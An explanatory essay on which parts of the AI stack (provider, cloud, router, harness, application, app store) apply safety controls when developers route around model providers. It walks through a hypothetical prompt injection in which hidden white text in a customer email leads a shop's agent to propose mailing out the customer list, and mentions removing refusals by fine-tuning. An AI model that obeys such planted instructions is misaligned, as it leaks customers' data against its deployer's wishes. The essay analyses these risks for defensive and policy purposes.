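# Where AI safety controls end up when developers route around platform providers

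## The layers of the AI stack and the ways around a model provider

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to written instructions. When connected to other software, it can also look up records, send messages and run code. Most businesses that use these models rent access to them instead of training their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies run models on servers, and a customer's software sends requests and receives answers over the internet. A company that sells access this way is called a hosted provider. The customer's software calls the model through an application programming interface (API). The deployer is the firm or person who builds the model into a product and offers it to users.

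A safety control is any measure that prevents, detects or punishes harmful use or behaviour of an AI system. The enforcement layer for a control is the part of the AI stack whose operator applies it. Providers are the obvious enforcement layer because every request crosses their servers, where they can check it, and they can close the accounts of customers who misuse the model. But developers can route around a provider, which means changing software, supplier or model so that the provider's controls no longer apply, whatever the motive.

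People disagree about who will apply safety controls once developers route around a model provider. Some expect hosted providers to keep applying them. Others expect the job to pass to developers of agent software and applications, or to clouds, model hubs and payment firms. More pessimistic observers expect many controls to disappear. Each of these four views concerns particular controls at particular layers.

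### Seven kinds of control

1. *Refusals trained into the model.* The model's maker trains it to decline certain requests, such as help with making a nerve agent. The tendency sits in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so it goes wherever the weights go.
2. *Input and output filters.* Separate programs scan the prompt before the model processes it, or the answer before the user gets it, and block whatever falls in a forbidden category.
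3. *Account monitoring and bans.* An operator looks for patterns across many requests from one customer, then warns the customer, slows the service or cuts it off.
4. *Identity checks.* The customer has to prove who they are before getting access.
5. *Tool permissions with human approval.* An agent is a model with access to tools, meaning functions such as "search the orders" or "send an email". Permissions limit which tools it can use, and approval makes a person confirm an action before it happens.
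6. *Review before distribution.* Somebody examines an application before the public can install it or connect it to their data.
7. *Contractual usage rules.* The customer agrees not to use the model for listed purposes, and the supplier can end the contract, or sue, if the customer does.

Identity checks are newer than most of the list and still apply only in some cases. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two kinds for certain models and features: business verification from official company records, and identity verification from a physical government ID, sometimes with a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, run by an outside company, Persona, for "a few use cases". Techzine reported that the privacy policy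 Anthropic introduced on July 8, 2026 lets it ask consumer-plan users for ID but does not cover business subscriptions.

### One email through the layers

A bicycle parts shop with eight employees might build an agent that reads customer email, looks up orders and writes replies. A customer emails to say that the wrong brake lever has arrived and asks for a refund. The email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the shop's customer list to an outside address. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection.

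The shop's software puts the email in a prompt and sends it through several companies' systems to the model. The answer returns by the same route. The layers are easiest to follow starting from the model.

**Model weights.** The weights are a very large file that keeps no log, and their maker learns nothing about their use unless it also runs the servers. The only control at this layer is the model's training. A well-trained model may disregard the hidden line, but suppose this one follows it and proposes both a polite reply about the brake lever and a second email with the customer list attached.

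**Hosted API.** The provider can process the full prompt and answer. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If a customer repeatedly crosses the high-risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it ends the customer's access to the model. It can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs, but they then take on responsibility for their users' conduct. OpenAI still scans the images they upload for child sexual abuse material and keeps flagged images for human review.

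A provider also needs to know which end user a request comes from. The shop can attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to each request. OpenAI recommends this so that one person's misuse is less likely to interrupt service for the whole organisation. It currently describes blocking individual identifiers only for suspicious biological or chemical activity. A stolen customer list falls outside that category, and there is a fair chance that nothing at this layer would catch it.

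**Cloud.** Many firms buy a model through a cloud company, which may then enforce safety controls in place of the model's maker. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own Azure service and doesn't pass customers' prompts to OpenAI. Microsoft runs the filters, and its own staff review samples flagged by the monitoring system. Amazon's AWS long had a comparable arrangement on its Bedrock service, but contract terms can quickly change such arrangements. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted that model at its launch in June 2026 had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would hold them for 30 days with human review. Anthropic said this was for safety, to catch new kinds of attack. Some customers objected that they had chosen Bedrock because data stayed inside it. Controls from several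 companies can also apply to one service, as when AWS lists the safeguards built into each model, the usage policy of each model's maker, and its own abuse detection.

**Router.** A router, or gateway, passes requests to any of several models through one interface. Its operator can read and block prompts, but most commercial operators promise to read little. OpenRouter stores metadata such as the length of each request, and generally keeps the text only if the customer opts in. The exceptions are suspected child sexual abuse material, for which it screens all traffic, and requests to certain models whose terms require retention to prevent abuse. The brake-lever email would pass through unblocked.

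**Orchestration framework or harness.** An orchestration framework is software, often open source, that links models to tools, memory and multi-step tasks. A harness is the program that runs one agent by sending prompts, carrying out tool calls and returning the results. Until this layer, the second email is only proposed text, and here the software would send it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for one widely used framework, describes how to pause before such an action. The developer lists the tools that need approval. When the model proposes using one of them, the program stops, saves its state, and waits for a person to approve the action, edit it, reject it, or supply an answer in place of the tool. An employee at the shop would find two outgoing emails waiting, approve the first and reject the second.

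But the shop has to switch this on and set it up properly. A developer who tires of approving every message can add a rule, such as pausing only emails to addresses outside the order system. LangChain's documentation warns that the program applies the rule again when it resumes. If the rule gives a different result the second time, the tool runs and the reviewer's answer has no effect, even if the reviewer rejected the action.

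**Application.** The shop is the deployer. Unlike any other operator, it knows who its customers are, what they ordered, and that no honest reply includes the customer list. It can also stop anything it likes, but it is less certain that deployers use that power. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents from public information and found that platforms for building agents generally leave guardrails to the customer as optional modules. Six of the 30 can start work on an event such as a new email and finish it with no human involved. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product, because the platform can't foresee every use and the deployer can't inspect the underlying model.

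**App store and payment.** The companies in the outermost layer decide whether a product reaches customers and whether its seller gets paid. They review the product as a whole and don't ordinarily see individual prompts. For an email agent, the main gatekeeper is the company that runs the mailbox. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires apps that want wide access to people's Google data to justify that access and submit a demonstration video. If the data passes through an outside server, the developer must also obtain a security assessment from a Google-approved assessor every year. Apps used only inside one organisation are exempt, so the shop could run the agent on its own mailbox without review, but would need a review to sell the agent to other shops. Google's process examines how the app handles data and would not necessarily reveal that the agent follows instructions written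 in white text.

Cloud companies call this division of duties the shared-responsibility model. In the original version, as AWS describes it, the cloud company is responsible for security "of" the cloud, and the customer is responsible for security "in" it, meaning data, applications and settings. Microsoft has extended the scheme to AI, dividing duties across the AI platform, the application built on it, and the people who use the application. How much falls to the customer depends on what it buys. If it buys a finished product, Microsoft handles most of the work. If it buys access to a model, Microsoft supplies a filter and the customer must secure its own application. If it rents a bare machine, it must arrange nearly everything, including the filter. For this reason, Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products. The scheme assigns duties but includes no mechanism for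 enforcing them, which is a real gap when the responsible party is a small business such as a bicycle shop.

### Five routes around the provider

Suppose the shop begins with an agent made by the model's own provider, running on that provider's API. It could leave in five ways.

The smallest change is to keep the model and run it in *a third-party harness*. The requests still reach the provider, so its filters, monitoring and contract still apply. But the tool permissions change, and they differ a good deal between harnesses. Staufer and colleagues note that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser proceeds without approval once the user has started a task. Providers have some power over this route. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had stopped customers from using flat-rate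 Claude subscriptions to run outside tools such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Customers could still use Claude in those tools if they paid by usage. The stated reasons were cost and capacity, not safety.

The shop could also send its requests to *another provider through a router*. This takes very little work. In LangChain's examples, the same agent runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or OpenRouter, and only the model's name changes. Nine of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues let the user choose among providers. The new provider's refusals, filters and rules then apply to the shop, and they may be stricter or looser. OpenRouter notes that each provider behind it also has its own data retention policy. Monitoring individual users can become harder too. Unless the shop labels its end users, OpenRouter presents them to the provider as a single account, and a block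 triggered by one person can affect everyone. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same remedy for a rival router, with a code for each end user.

*A reseller* buys access in its own name and sells it on. The provider has checked the reseller's identity but not its customers' identities, and it sees their traffic mixed together. If the provider bans the account, it cuts off honest and dishonest customers alike, and any of them can sign up with another reseller. Some resellers operate openly, while undisclosed ones, called shadow APIs, claim to give access to a provider's model through their own credentials and may not supply the model the buyer paid for.

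The last two routes replace the hosted model with an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, gives Meta's LLaMA, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as examples, and notes that users of LLaMA can host it where they like and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own material. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. If the shop runs such a model on *a rented server*, the cloud company can see that the machine is in use and the bill is paid, but it isn't reading the email. It can close the account if someone complains. If the shop runs the model on *its own machine*, no outside operator handles the requests at all. Programs for this are free and easy to find, and Zed, the maker of a code editor, offers local models in the same menu as hosted ones.

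| Control | Third-party harness | Another provider, via router | Reseller | Open weights, rented server | Open weights, own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Kept | New model's refusals | Kept, if the model is genuine | New model's refusals, removable | New model's refusals, removable |
| Input and output filters | Kept | New provider's filters | Kept, if the model is genuine | Lost unless the shop adds them | Lost unless the shop adds them |
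| Account monitoring and bans | Kept | New provider's, sometimes blurred | Weak: provider sees only the reseller | Cloud can close the account | Lost |
| Identity checks | Kept | Up to the router and new provider | Cover the reseller only | Cloud's sign-up checks only | Lost |
| Tool permissions and approval | New harness's settings | Up to the shop | Up to the shop | Up to the shop | Up to the shop |
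| Review before distribution | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Contractual usage rules | Kept | New provider's and router's | Reseller's, in practice | Model licence and cloud's terms | Model licence |

Google's review is the same in every column because it depends on access to the mailbox, not on which model reads the mail. Human approval is nearly as independent of the provider. For the brake-lever email, the shop would be safer with a downloaded model and an employee checking outgoing messages than with the best hosted model and nobody checking. But if a fraudster builds the same agent to write scam emails, human approval is useless because the fraudster is the one approving them. The controls that could stop a dishonest deployer are mostly run by outside companies, and those controls become fewer from left to right.

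### Platforms, and why developers move

Economists have studied a similar situation in other markets. They call a business a two-sided platform if it connects two groups that each benefit from the other's presence. Diners, for example, want a food-delivery app with many restaurants, and restaurants want one with many diners. A restaurant that takes orders through two apps is multi-homing, while one that uses a single app is single-homing. In AI, a router is a two-sided platform that connects developers with model providers. A company that sells only its own model through an API looks more like an ordinary supplier, until it adds a store where developers can reach its users.

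Suppose a delivery app drops a restaurant for a dirty kitchen. A single-homing restaurant loses its delivery trade and has a strong reason to clean up, while a multi-homing restaurant's orders move to another app and its kitchen stays dirty. Displacement is the share of blocked harmful activity that continues through another supplier. If a model provider shuts down 100 scam operations and 60 resume elsewhere, displacement is 60%, and the ban has still stopped 40. Displacement is different from the share of developers who leave, because most of those developers were doing nothing harmful.

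Multi-homing is already common among AI developers. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used OpenRouter data and found that apps often use several models at the same time. The data probably overstate how common this is, because people who sign up to a router are more likely than most to want several models. But large companies also tend to add providers and keep the old ones. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites an outside market report in which only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a vendor they already had.

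Most developers who switch do so for price, quality or reliability. Price may be the weakest of these motives so far. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on OpenRouter, found that price alone explained little about which models people used. After Anthropic's change in April, Axios found some users looking into local models to avoid usage limits. None of these motives involves escaping a safety control, but switching removes the control anyway. The bicycle shop might change one line of code to get faster answers from a new model, and lose a filter that nobody there knew it had.

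Sometimes software makes the choice. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes systems that pick a model for each query to save money; one, RouteLLM, cut costs by 85% on one standard test and 45% on another. These systems weigh cost against answer quality. Unless somebody adds safety controls to that calculation, two emails that arrive a minute apart can go to different providers, with different filters and rules.

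## The view that hosted model providers will keep the controls

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, then the largest language model, without releasing the weights. It had published the weights of its previous model, GPT-2, after first holding back the larger versions. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so big that few organisations except large companies could have run them. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse. Because nobody could predict what people would do with the models, the company thought it "inherently safer to release them via an API and broaden access over time".

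Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned this practice into a general theory. Structured access means giving people controlled, arm's-length access to an AI system, so that they can't use it harmfully or get around the restrictions by altering or copying it. The theory depends on a model being both information and a tool, so a company can let people use the model in certain ways without giving them the file.

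Shevlane doubts that a company can get the same effect by publishing some of the information and withholding the rest. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online had a complete working version. A hosted provider can control how people use a model much more precisely. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and reviewed uses involving social media posts case by case.

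An obvious objection is that this gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights wouldn't share that power, because everyone could use the model but nobody would have a say in how others used it. He argues that sharing the power would require governments or independent bodies to set rules for the provider's decisions. This reply addresses who should be in charge, but not whether providers will keep enforcing controls when their customers can leave.

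### From an argument to a prediction

The case for expecting controls to stay with hosted providers has four premises:

1. Companies host the most capable models and keep the weights, so anyone who wants those models has to deal with a provider.
2. A provider sees many customers' traffic and can recognise misuse that no single customer would notice.
3. A provider can change or withdraw access after release.
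4. Monitoring is cheaper at scale, because a provider can build one system and run it on everybody's requests.

The claim about capability is true, but only temporarily. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. So a provider has sole control of a new ability for some months, and after that it controls only one of several ways to get it.

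There is good evidence that seeing many customers helps a provider learn about misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, which it had planned for much less. A pilot study showed that one early precaution, capping the length of answers to make long propaganda articles harder to write, had little effect on rule-breaking. A firm with one application would probably have seen too few cases to learn any of this. But these are OpenAI's own figures, and they cover only the misuse it caught.

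The cost premise holds for designing a classifier (a program that sorts requests into categories such as "harmless" and "high risk") and hiring investigators, which are largely fixed costs that a big provider can spread over many customers. Shevlane notes that small developers and academic labs may be unable to afford the infrastructure, and suggests a shared host for their models. The premise holds less well for running the monitor, because every request takes some computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If that figure held for ordinary customer traffic, a rival that skipped the monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing.

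Even if all four premises hold, they show only that providers are well placed to enforce controls. The prediction also requires that providers value enforcement more than the customers they lose and the computing they use to enforce it. OpenAI's reasons from 2020 suggest incentives both for and against enforcement, since the API that lets the company cut off a harmful customer is also how it earns its money.

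### How a provider enforces its rules

A company might sell a homework helper, built on OpenAI's API, to 20,000 pupils. One of them, or someone posing as a pupil, might keep asking how to grow a dangerous bacterium.

OpenAI may have checked the company before any of this happens. When it introduced verification for organisations, it explained that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies, Dataconomy reported. A company that fails the check can keep the access it already has, so verification mostly protects OpenAI's newest releases.

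By using the API, the homework company also accepts OpenAI's usage policy. The company is then largely responsible for knowing its own users. OpenAI advises developers to make people register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further, though a homework app for children is unlikely to ask for either.

Once OpenAI's classifier flags the questions about bacteria, the warnings and eventual cut-off apply by default to the whole organisation, so one pupil's questions could leave the other 19,999 without homework help. If the app sends a safety identifier for each pupil, OpenAI can act against that pupil alone. When it is confident that the pupil has broken the rules, it can block that identifier from its models altogether, and it currently has no way to unblock an identifier.

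The block works only if the homework company cooperates. Sending the codes is optional, and they don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so the app has to send them separately for each. OpenAI also tells developers to make sure that a blocked user can't open another account. Anthropic and Meta accept such codes too, according to Vercel.

The other leading providers have moved in the same direction. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each could not rule out that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, all three responded with stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Three competitors chose the more expensive course within months of one another, which is decent evidence that providers will keep the controls. It is less certain how well the controls worked, because Bengio and colleagues also reported that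 skilled attackers, given ten attempts, could still get past models' safeguards about half the time.

For the most dangerous abilities, providers increasingly decide who may use them. OpenAI has a special access programme for life scientists whose legitimate work the ordinary filters would block. It has gone further with hacking. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

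Members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme must now also log in with a hardware passkey, a small physical device that proves who is signing in. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* dates the requirement to September 1, 2026. A device is much harder to share with many people than a password, so the requirement also makes access harder to resell.

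Providers have since added cryptography to the list. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Both companies are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

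This illustrates the premise about changing access. The two companies could still narrow what the commercial models would help with after customers had started using them. The maker of a downloadable model could not have done that for copies already in circulation.

Neither company expects the restriction to last forever. The statement notes that American labs aren't the only ones doing research, and the two companies endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027. In effect, the safeguards allow time for repairs, and a lead of some months over open-weight models may be enough for that.

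### The rise and fall of pre-launch review

OpenAI once had a much stricter control and gave it up. In 2020, the company had to approve every application built on GPT-3 before it could go live. Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and what the developer would do about misuse. They worried more about a program that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject than about one that answered questions on a single topic.

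Packt's *Going live*, a guide for developers, explains that an application counted as live once it served more than five people, even if they all worked for the same company. A developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately and perhaps permanently. OpenAI's review form required a video of the application running and responding to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. The company aimed to reply within two business days.

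OpenAI dismantled this system in three steps. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for the API and attributed this to "safety progress", including a free content filter for developers (OpenAI, 2021). Applications still needed approval before launch. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, said the rate of misuse so far had "been really, really low" (Axios, *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open*, 2021).

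The second step came on October 25, 2022. Developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer. OpenAI's simplified form let them launch immediately if the application complied with the company's policies and they sent a code for each end user. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person welcomed the end of long delays. Another worried about spending months on a product and then discovering that they had misunderstood the rules.

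On March 1, 2023, OpenAI abolished its review of applications. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the company described the change as "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring". A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* that reviewers had approved "the overwhelming majority" of applications and that monitoring had improved significantly over the past year. The spokesperson said OpenAI would now watch traffic and investigate applications that looked suspicious.

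That explanation is plausible, but the approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks. A high rate could mean that the reviewers were finding very little, or that people with bad intentions never applied because they knew they would have to submit a video and explain themselves. In the second case, the review would have been a strong deterrent.

Competition is the other possible explanation for OpenAI ending the review. By November 2021, developers could rent Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, or download GPT-J, a much smaller model from the volunteer group EleutherAI. The maker of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, was one customer that turned to other models. By October 2022, developers could also download BLOOM, an open model about as large as GPT-3. In the last week of February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, which was at first available only to approved researchers. Anthropic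 and Google announced APIs for their own models about two weeks after OpenAI ended the review.

Each relaxation followed a rival's arrival, but new models were appearing so often that almost any date would have followed one. The details don't point to a particular competitor either. OpenAI made the biggest change, letting developers launch without waiting, in October 2022, when it probably still had the strongest model on general sale. Claude and Google's API came too late to have taken customers from OpenAI by then, although it may well have expected them.

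Even a company with no rivals might have done the same. Reviewing applications by hand takes staff, and tens of thousands of developers were already using the API in 2021. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had received more than $1 billion in investment, expected revenue of $200 million in 2023, and was under growing pressure to make a profit. Its president, Greg Brockman, told TechCrunch that one of the company's biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers". Better monitoring, fear of rivals and the wish to grow could each explain what happened. Distinguishing between them would require knowing how much misuse the reviewers used to stop and how much of that misuse the monitoring later missed, but OpenAI has published neither figure.

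OpenAI kept enforcing its rules throughout, but it now did so after launch instead of before, and developers had to judge for themselves whether they were complying. OpenAI now only recommends the code for each end user, which it had required for launch under the simplified form. Its concern about open-ended applications also faded. Shevlane had described OpenAI as keen to stop developers from building general chatbots on GPT-3, but when the company ended the pre-launch review, the first customer it featured was Snap, which had built a general chatbot for Snapchat.

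OpenAI still requires review before launch in one part of its business, where it approves or rejects the plugins that developers submit for its users to install. These developers want to reach OpenAI's existing customers, and can't do that by switching to another model.

### If a rival drops its safeguards

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Some of these frameworks allow a company to weaken its safeguards if its competitors lack them, which counts against the view that providers will keep the controls.

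OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest example. The April 2025 version, which the company still cited when it assessed Astra in September 2026, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

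There is a respectable argument for such a clause. If everyone whom OpenAI turns away can get the same help from a competitor, its refusal prevents very little harm and still loses it customers. But when several companies reason this way, each can point to the least careful of the others, and the standard for all of them falls towards that company's. OpenAI's promise to keep its standard above the rival's slows the decline, but its standard still depends on the rival's.

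Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies had also softened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

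The law adds some pressure, though perhaps less than it seems to. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But a company that relaxes its safeguards under an exception in that framework has arguably not violated it.

OpenAI's recent actions are more encouraging than what its framework permits. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework as Astra approached the critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and required stronger safeguards, while the company was competing hard with Anthropic and preparing to go public. But the clause about rivals won't be fully tested until another company offers the same abilities with fewer restrictions.

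### Traffic the provider can't see

A provider can act only on what it sees, and customers have persuaded providers to look at less. On the day OpenAI replaced its review with monitoring, it also set a default limit of 30 days on keeping API data and offered some customers stricter terms. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in a tweet quoted by Gizmodo (2023) that the company was open to keeping data for less time "on a case-by-case basis".

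The two policies can coexist up to a point, because a classifier can score a request as it arrives and the provider can then delete the text. That is enough to catch someone who asks outright for a nerve agent. It is much less effective against someone who spreads a project over two months of innocent-looking questions, because the provider has already deleted the early questions by the time a pattern appears. Investigators also need the text to review what happened. OpenAI's exemptions go to customers it has approved, which lowers the risk, but an approved company can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

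Selling a model through cloud companies also splits up the evidence of misuse. When OpenAI launched its commercial API for ChatGPT's model, Fortune (2023) observed that OpenAI could end up competing for customers with Microsoft, its investor. Microsoft does not share its customers' prompts with OpenAI, so each company would see only part of the activity of a fraudster with accounts at both. The premise that a provider sees misuse across many customers is therefore weaker for a model that several companies sell.

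Providers have begun to regain some of this visibility. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, which still leaves out some customers. Anthropic went further by requiring Amazon's cloud customers to share their Claude Fable 5 traffic. It could do so because they wanted that particular model, but this will be harder once they can get an equally good one from a company without that requirement.

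## The view that frameworks and application builders will take over the controls

Even a provider that reads every request may be unable to tell which ones are harmful. The best-known statement of this problem is *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in March 2024. They argue that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model, so most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Some people conclude that controls will pass to the developers of agent software and applications, who decide what an agent is for and what it can access.

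Engineers in other fields already assess safety for a particular use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. By contrast, researchers usually consider the most capable AI models apart from any particular application.

### One email, two senders

Suppose someone asks a model to write a friendly email asking Dana to confirm her delivery address by 5 pm, with room for a link. The email is ordinary customer service if it comes from the bicycle parts shop where Dana ordered a wheel, but if a fraudster sends it with a link to a fake login page, it is phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

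The two requests are identical, so the model and any filter that looks at one request at a time have to treat them alike. Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example of this. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the fraudster doesn't need to show the model. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

They apply the same reasoning to propaganda. Someone could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add a misleading message elsewhere. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much damage as false ones.

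The essay allows a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, so it makes sense to train models to refuse these requests. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They corrected the essay but added that many developers reasonably refuse all requests for nude images, because this burdens honest users much less than refusing all requests for emails would. This suggests that a control can work inside the model, even without context, if a blanket refusal doesn't burden honest users much.

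Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes care. They disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is worthwhile.

A provider can also obtain some of the missing context by establishing who the customer is, as OpenAI does in its special access programme for life scientists, or by reviewing an account's past requests. If one account asks for the same email to 4,000 people who are supposedly customers of 40 different shops, an investigator will probably suspect misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and consider it far easier to find misuse by looking back over an account's hundreds of requests than to build safety into a model. However, they complained in 2024 that companies had published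 little evidence of how well such monitoring worked.

### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers faced a similar question decades earlier. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which jobs a computer network should do and which it should leave to the programs that use it. Their end-to-end argument is that if a function needs the knowledge and help of the application at each end of the connection, the network can't supply it completely by itself, although a partial version may improve performance.

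Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check each piece of data for errors in transit, but the first computer's disk may misread the file, or a program may garble it while copying. To be sure the copy is correct, the receiving program has to read it back from storage, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and compare it with the original's. Once the program does that, the network's checks only reduce how often it has to repeat the transfer.

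A network at MIT, for example, checked data as it travelled between gateways, the machines that joined one local network to another, but not while it sat in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers who assumed the network was reliable repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through that gateway, and they had to correct the damaged files by hand from old printouts.

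Like the check between gateways, a provider's filter catches some problems, but it can't confirm that Dana is a real customer with a real order. The shop's application can look up her order before it sends the email, and it can reject any link to a site outside the shop's. A deployer who skips these checks because "the provider filters everything" is making the same mistake as the MIT programmers, who relied on the gateway check.

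The fraudster's version of the email is a much harder case for this argument. The fraudster's application also contains all the relevant facts, including the address of the fake page. But an end-to-end control depends on the developer's cooperation as well as those facts, and the fraudster who wrote this application won't cooperate.

Saltzer and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. They call their argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule", and tell designers to identify the ends with care. They also describe a case in which the network should encrypt all traffic, even though applications need their own encryption, so that a misbehaving user or program can't expose information outside the system. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, goes further and makes trust an important criterion for deciding where a function belongs.

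In the fraud case, the endpoint that needs protection is Dana's mailbox. Her email company can check where the link leads, which the model had no information about. Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same conclusion by a different argument, since they consider email scanners and blacklists of harmful web addresses the best defence against phishing. Both arguments favour moving controls out of the model, but they support giving those controls to the application builder only when the builder is honest.

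### What the surrounding software can enforce

An honest deployer can do a lot to control a model through the harness, the software around it. Because the harness carries out the model's actions, a limit set there holds even when the model follows a hidden instruction.

The simplest limit is a tool allowlist, a list of the tools or commands an agent may use. The shop could let its agent look up one order at a time and send email, but give it no tool for exporting the customer list. LangChain's *Security Policy* advises developers to assume that a model may use any permission it has in any way the permission allows. If the model's database password allows deletion, the developer should expect that the model may delete data, so a read-only password is safer.

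A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's programs run, so that a bad command can't damage the rest of the machine. It can be combined with approval steps. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how that open-source agent does this. When the agent is sandboxed, it can run a command on the real machine only if the general policy, the allowlist and, where required, the user all permit it. A setting called "full" skips the approvals.

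In the guide to its agent software, OpenAI recommends filtering at several points, with input checks to block forbidden requests before the main model runs, output checks for the final answer, and separate checks around each tool call. Logs don't prevent anything by themselves, but the shop can use them to find out afterwards which email caused the trouble and what else the agent did.

A router can do less, because it doesn't run the shop's tools. It can filter text and cap spending, but it can't stop the harness from sending an email.

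### Which controls are on by default

LangChain leaves nearly all of these choices to the developer. LangChain's *Guardrails* describes filters and human approval as "middleware", code that the developer adds around the model and tool calls. An agent without middleware has only the controls that come with its model and provider. The developer can also delete any middleware they added, usually by removing a few lines.

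Adding a control doesn't guarantee that it covers the dangerous case. LangChain's ready-made filter for personal information checks the user's messages by default, but not the model's answers or the results that tools return. If the shop installed it to protect the customer list and left the settings alone, the list could go from the database into an outgoing email without the filter checking it. The built-in categories cover email addresses and credit card numbers but not names or home addresses, so the shop would have to write its own detector for those.

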